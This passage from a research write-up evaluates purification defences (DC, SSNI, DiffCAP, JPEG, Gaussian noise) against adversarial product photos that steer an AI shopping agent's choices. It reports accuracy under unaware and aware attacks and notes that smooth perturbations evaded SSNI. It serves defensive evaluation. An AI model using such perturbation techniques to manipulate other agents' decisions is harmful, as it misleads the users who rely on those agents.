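The study then tested whether selective purification helped. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise to the 15% of the page that most strongly activates the model's image-processing layers, and less elsewhere. SSNI estimates a separate noise level for each tile. The study compared both methods with simpler versions, using attacks designed without taking the purifier into account. Noise levels are given as fractions of the diffusion model's full range.

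| Purifier | Clean accuracy (200 pages) | Accuracy under attack (60 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| DC | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| DC without its mask | 90.3% | 84.2% |
| SSNI | 90.5% | 56.7% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.175 | 90.5% | 75.0% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.048 | 91.5% | 33.3% |

The mask made no reliable difference. The gap of 3.3 points has a 95% interval from −1.7 to 9.2, and it shrank to 1.6 points on 273 further pages. SSNI did much worse than a fixed level with the same clean accuracy. Its estimates were still of some use, since it beat a fixed level of 0.048, the average it chose on attacked pages, by 23 points. But when the attacker used smooth, gradual changes, SSNI's average level on the altered photo rose only from 0.0785 to 0.0793. The estimator barely distinguished these changes from ordinary picture content, so the attack got past SSNI without using any knowledge of it.

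The study also ran attacks designed for each defence, using exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers and BPDA for JPEG.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Fixed diffusion noise of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more noise outside the mask | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
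| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

DiffCAP adds noise until the model's summary of the image stops changing much. The aware attack continued from the unaware one for another 60 steps, so some of each drop may come from the longer search. Even so, the diffusion purifiers with enough noise were clearly more robust than JPEG or Gaussian noise. DC's advantage over a fixed level of 0.2 is too small to be reliable on 60 pages, and the study didn't run the aware attack on DC without its mask. The results for SSNI and DiffCAP are even less precise, with SSNI's 30.0% having an interval from 10% to 50%.

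Accuracy with the diffusion purifiers would probably also fall under a longer attack. On a subset of 20 pages, tripling the number of attack steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy from 95% to 80% with the fixed level, and from 97.5% to 95% with DC. DC with more noise outside the mask, which did best in the table, was not tested against this longer attack.

### When an attacker might not know about the defence

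It is reasonable to assume that the attacker doesn't know about the purifier if the perturbations were made before the defender installed it. The assumption may also be reasonable for attacks aimed at many systems at once, if no single target is worth the effort of adapting the attack.

The assumption is much less likely to hold when the attacker has time, a strong incentive and a way to see the results. A seller can upload new photos repeatedly and watch which products the agent picks. If the agent's model and the purifier are both public, the seller can also prepare the attack privately. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) says that many denoising defences work only against attackers who are unaware of them, and that this is far from sufficient in practice.

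Kayhan and Yan justify giving the attacker full access to the deepfake detector by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything except its key is public. But their main tests keep the purifier secret. The same principle implies that the attacker should know how the gate works and what its threshold is.

Keeping part of the preprocessing secret can still make an attack harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studied Magika, an openly available model that identifies file types from selected bytes. When the defender secretly changed which bytes the model read, attacks prepared on the public version transferred much less often, but with larger perturbations they again succeeded almost every time.
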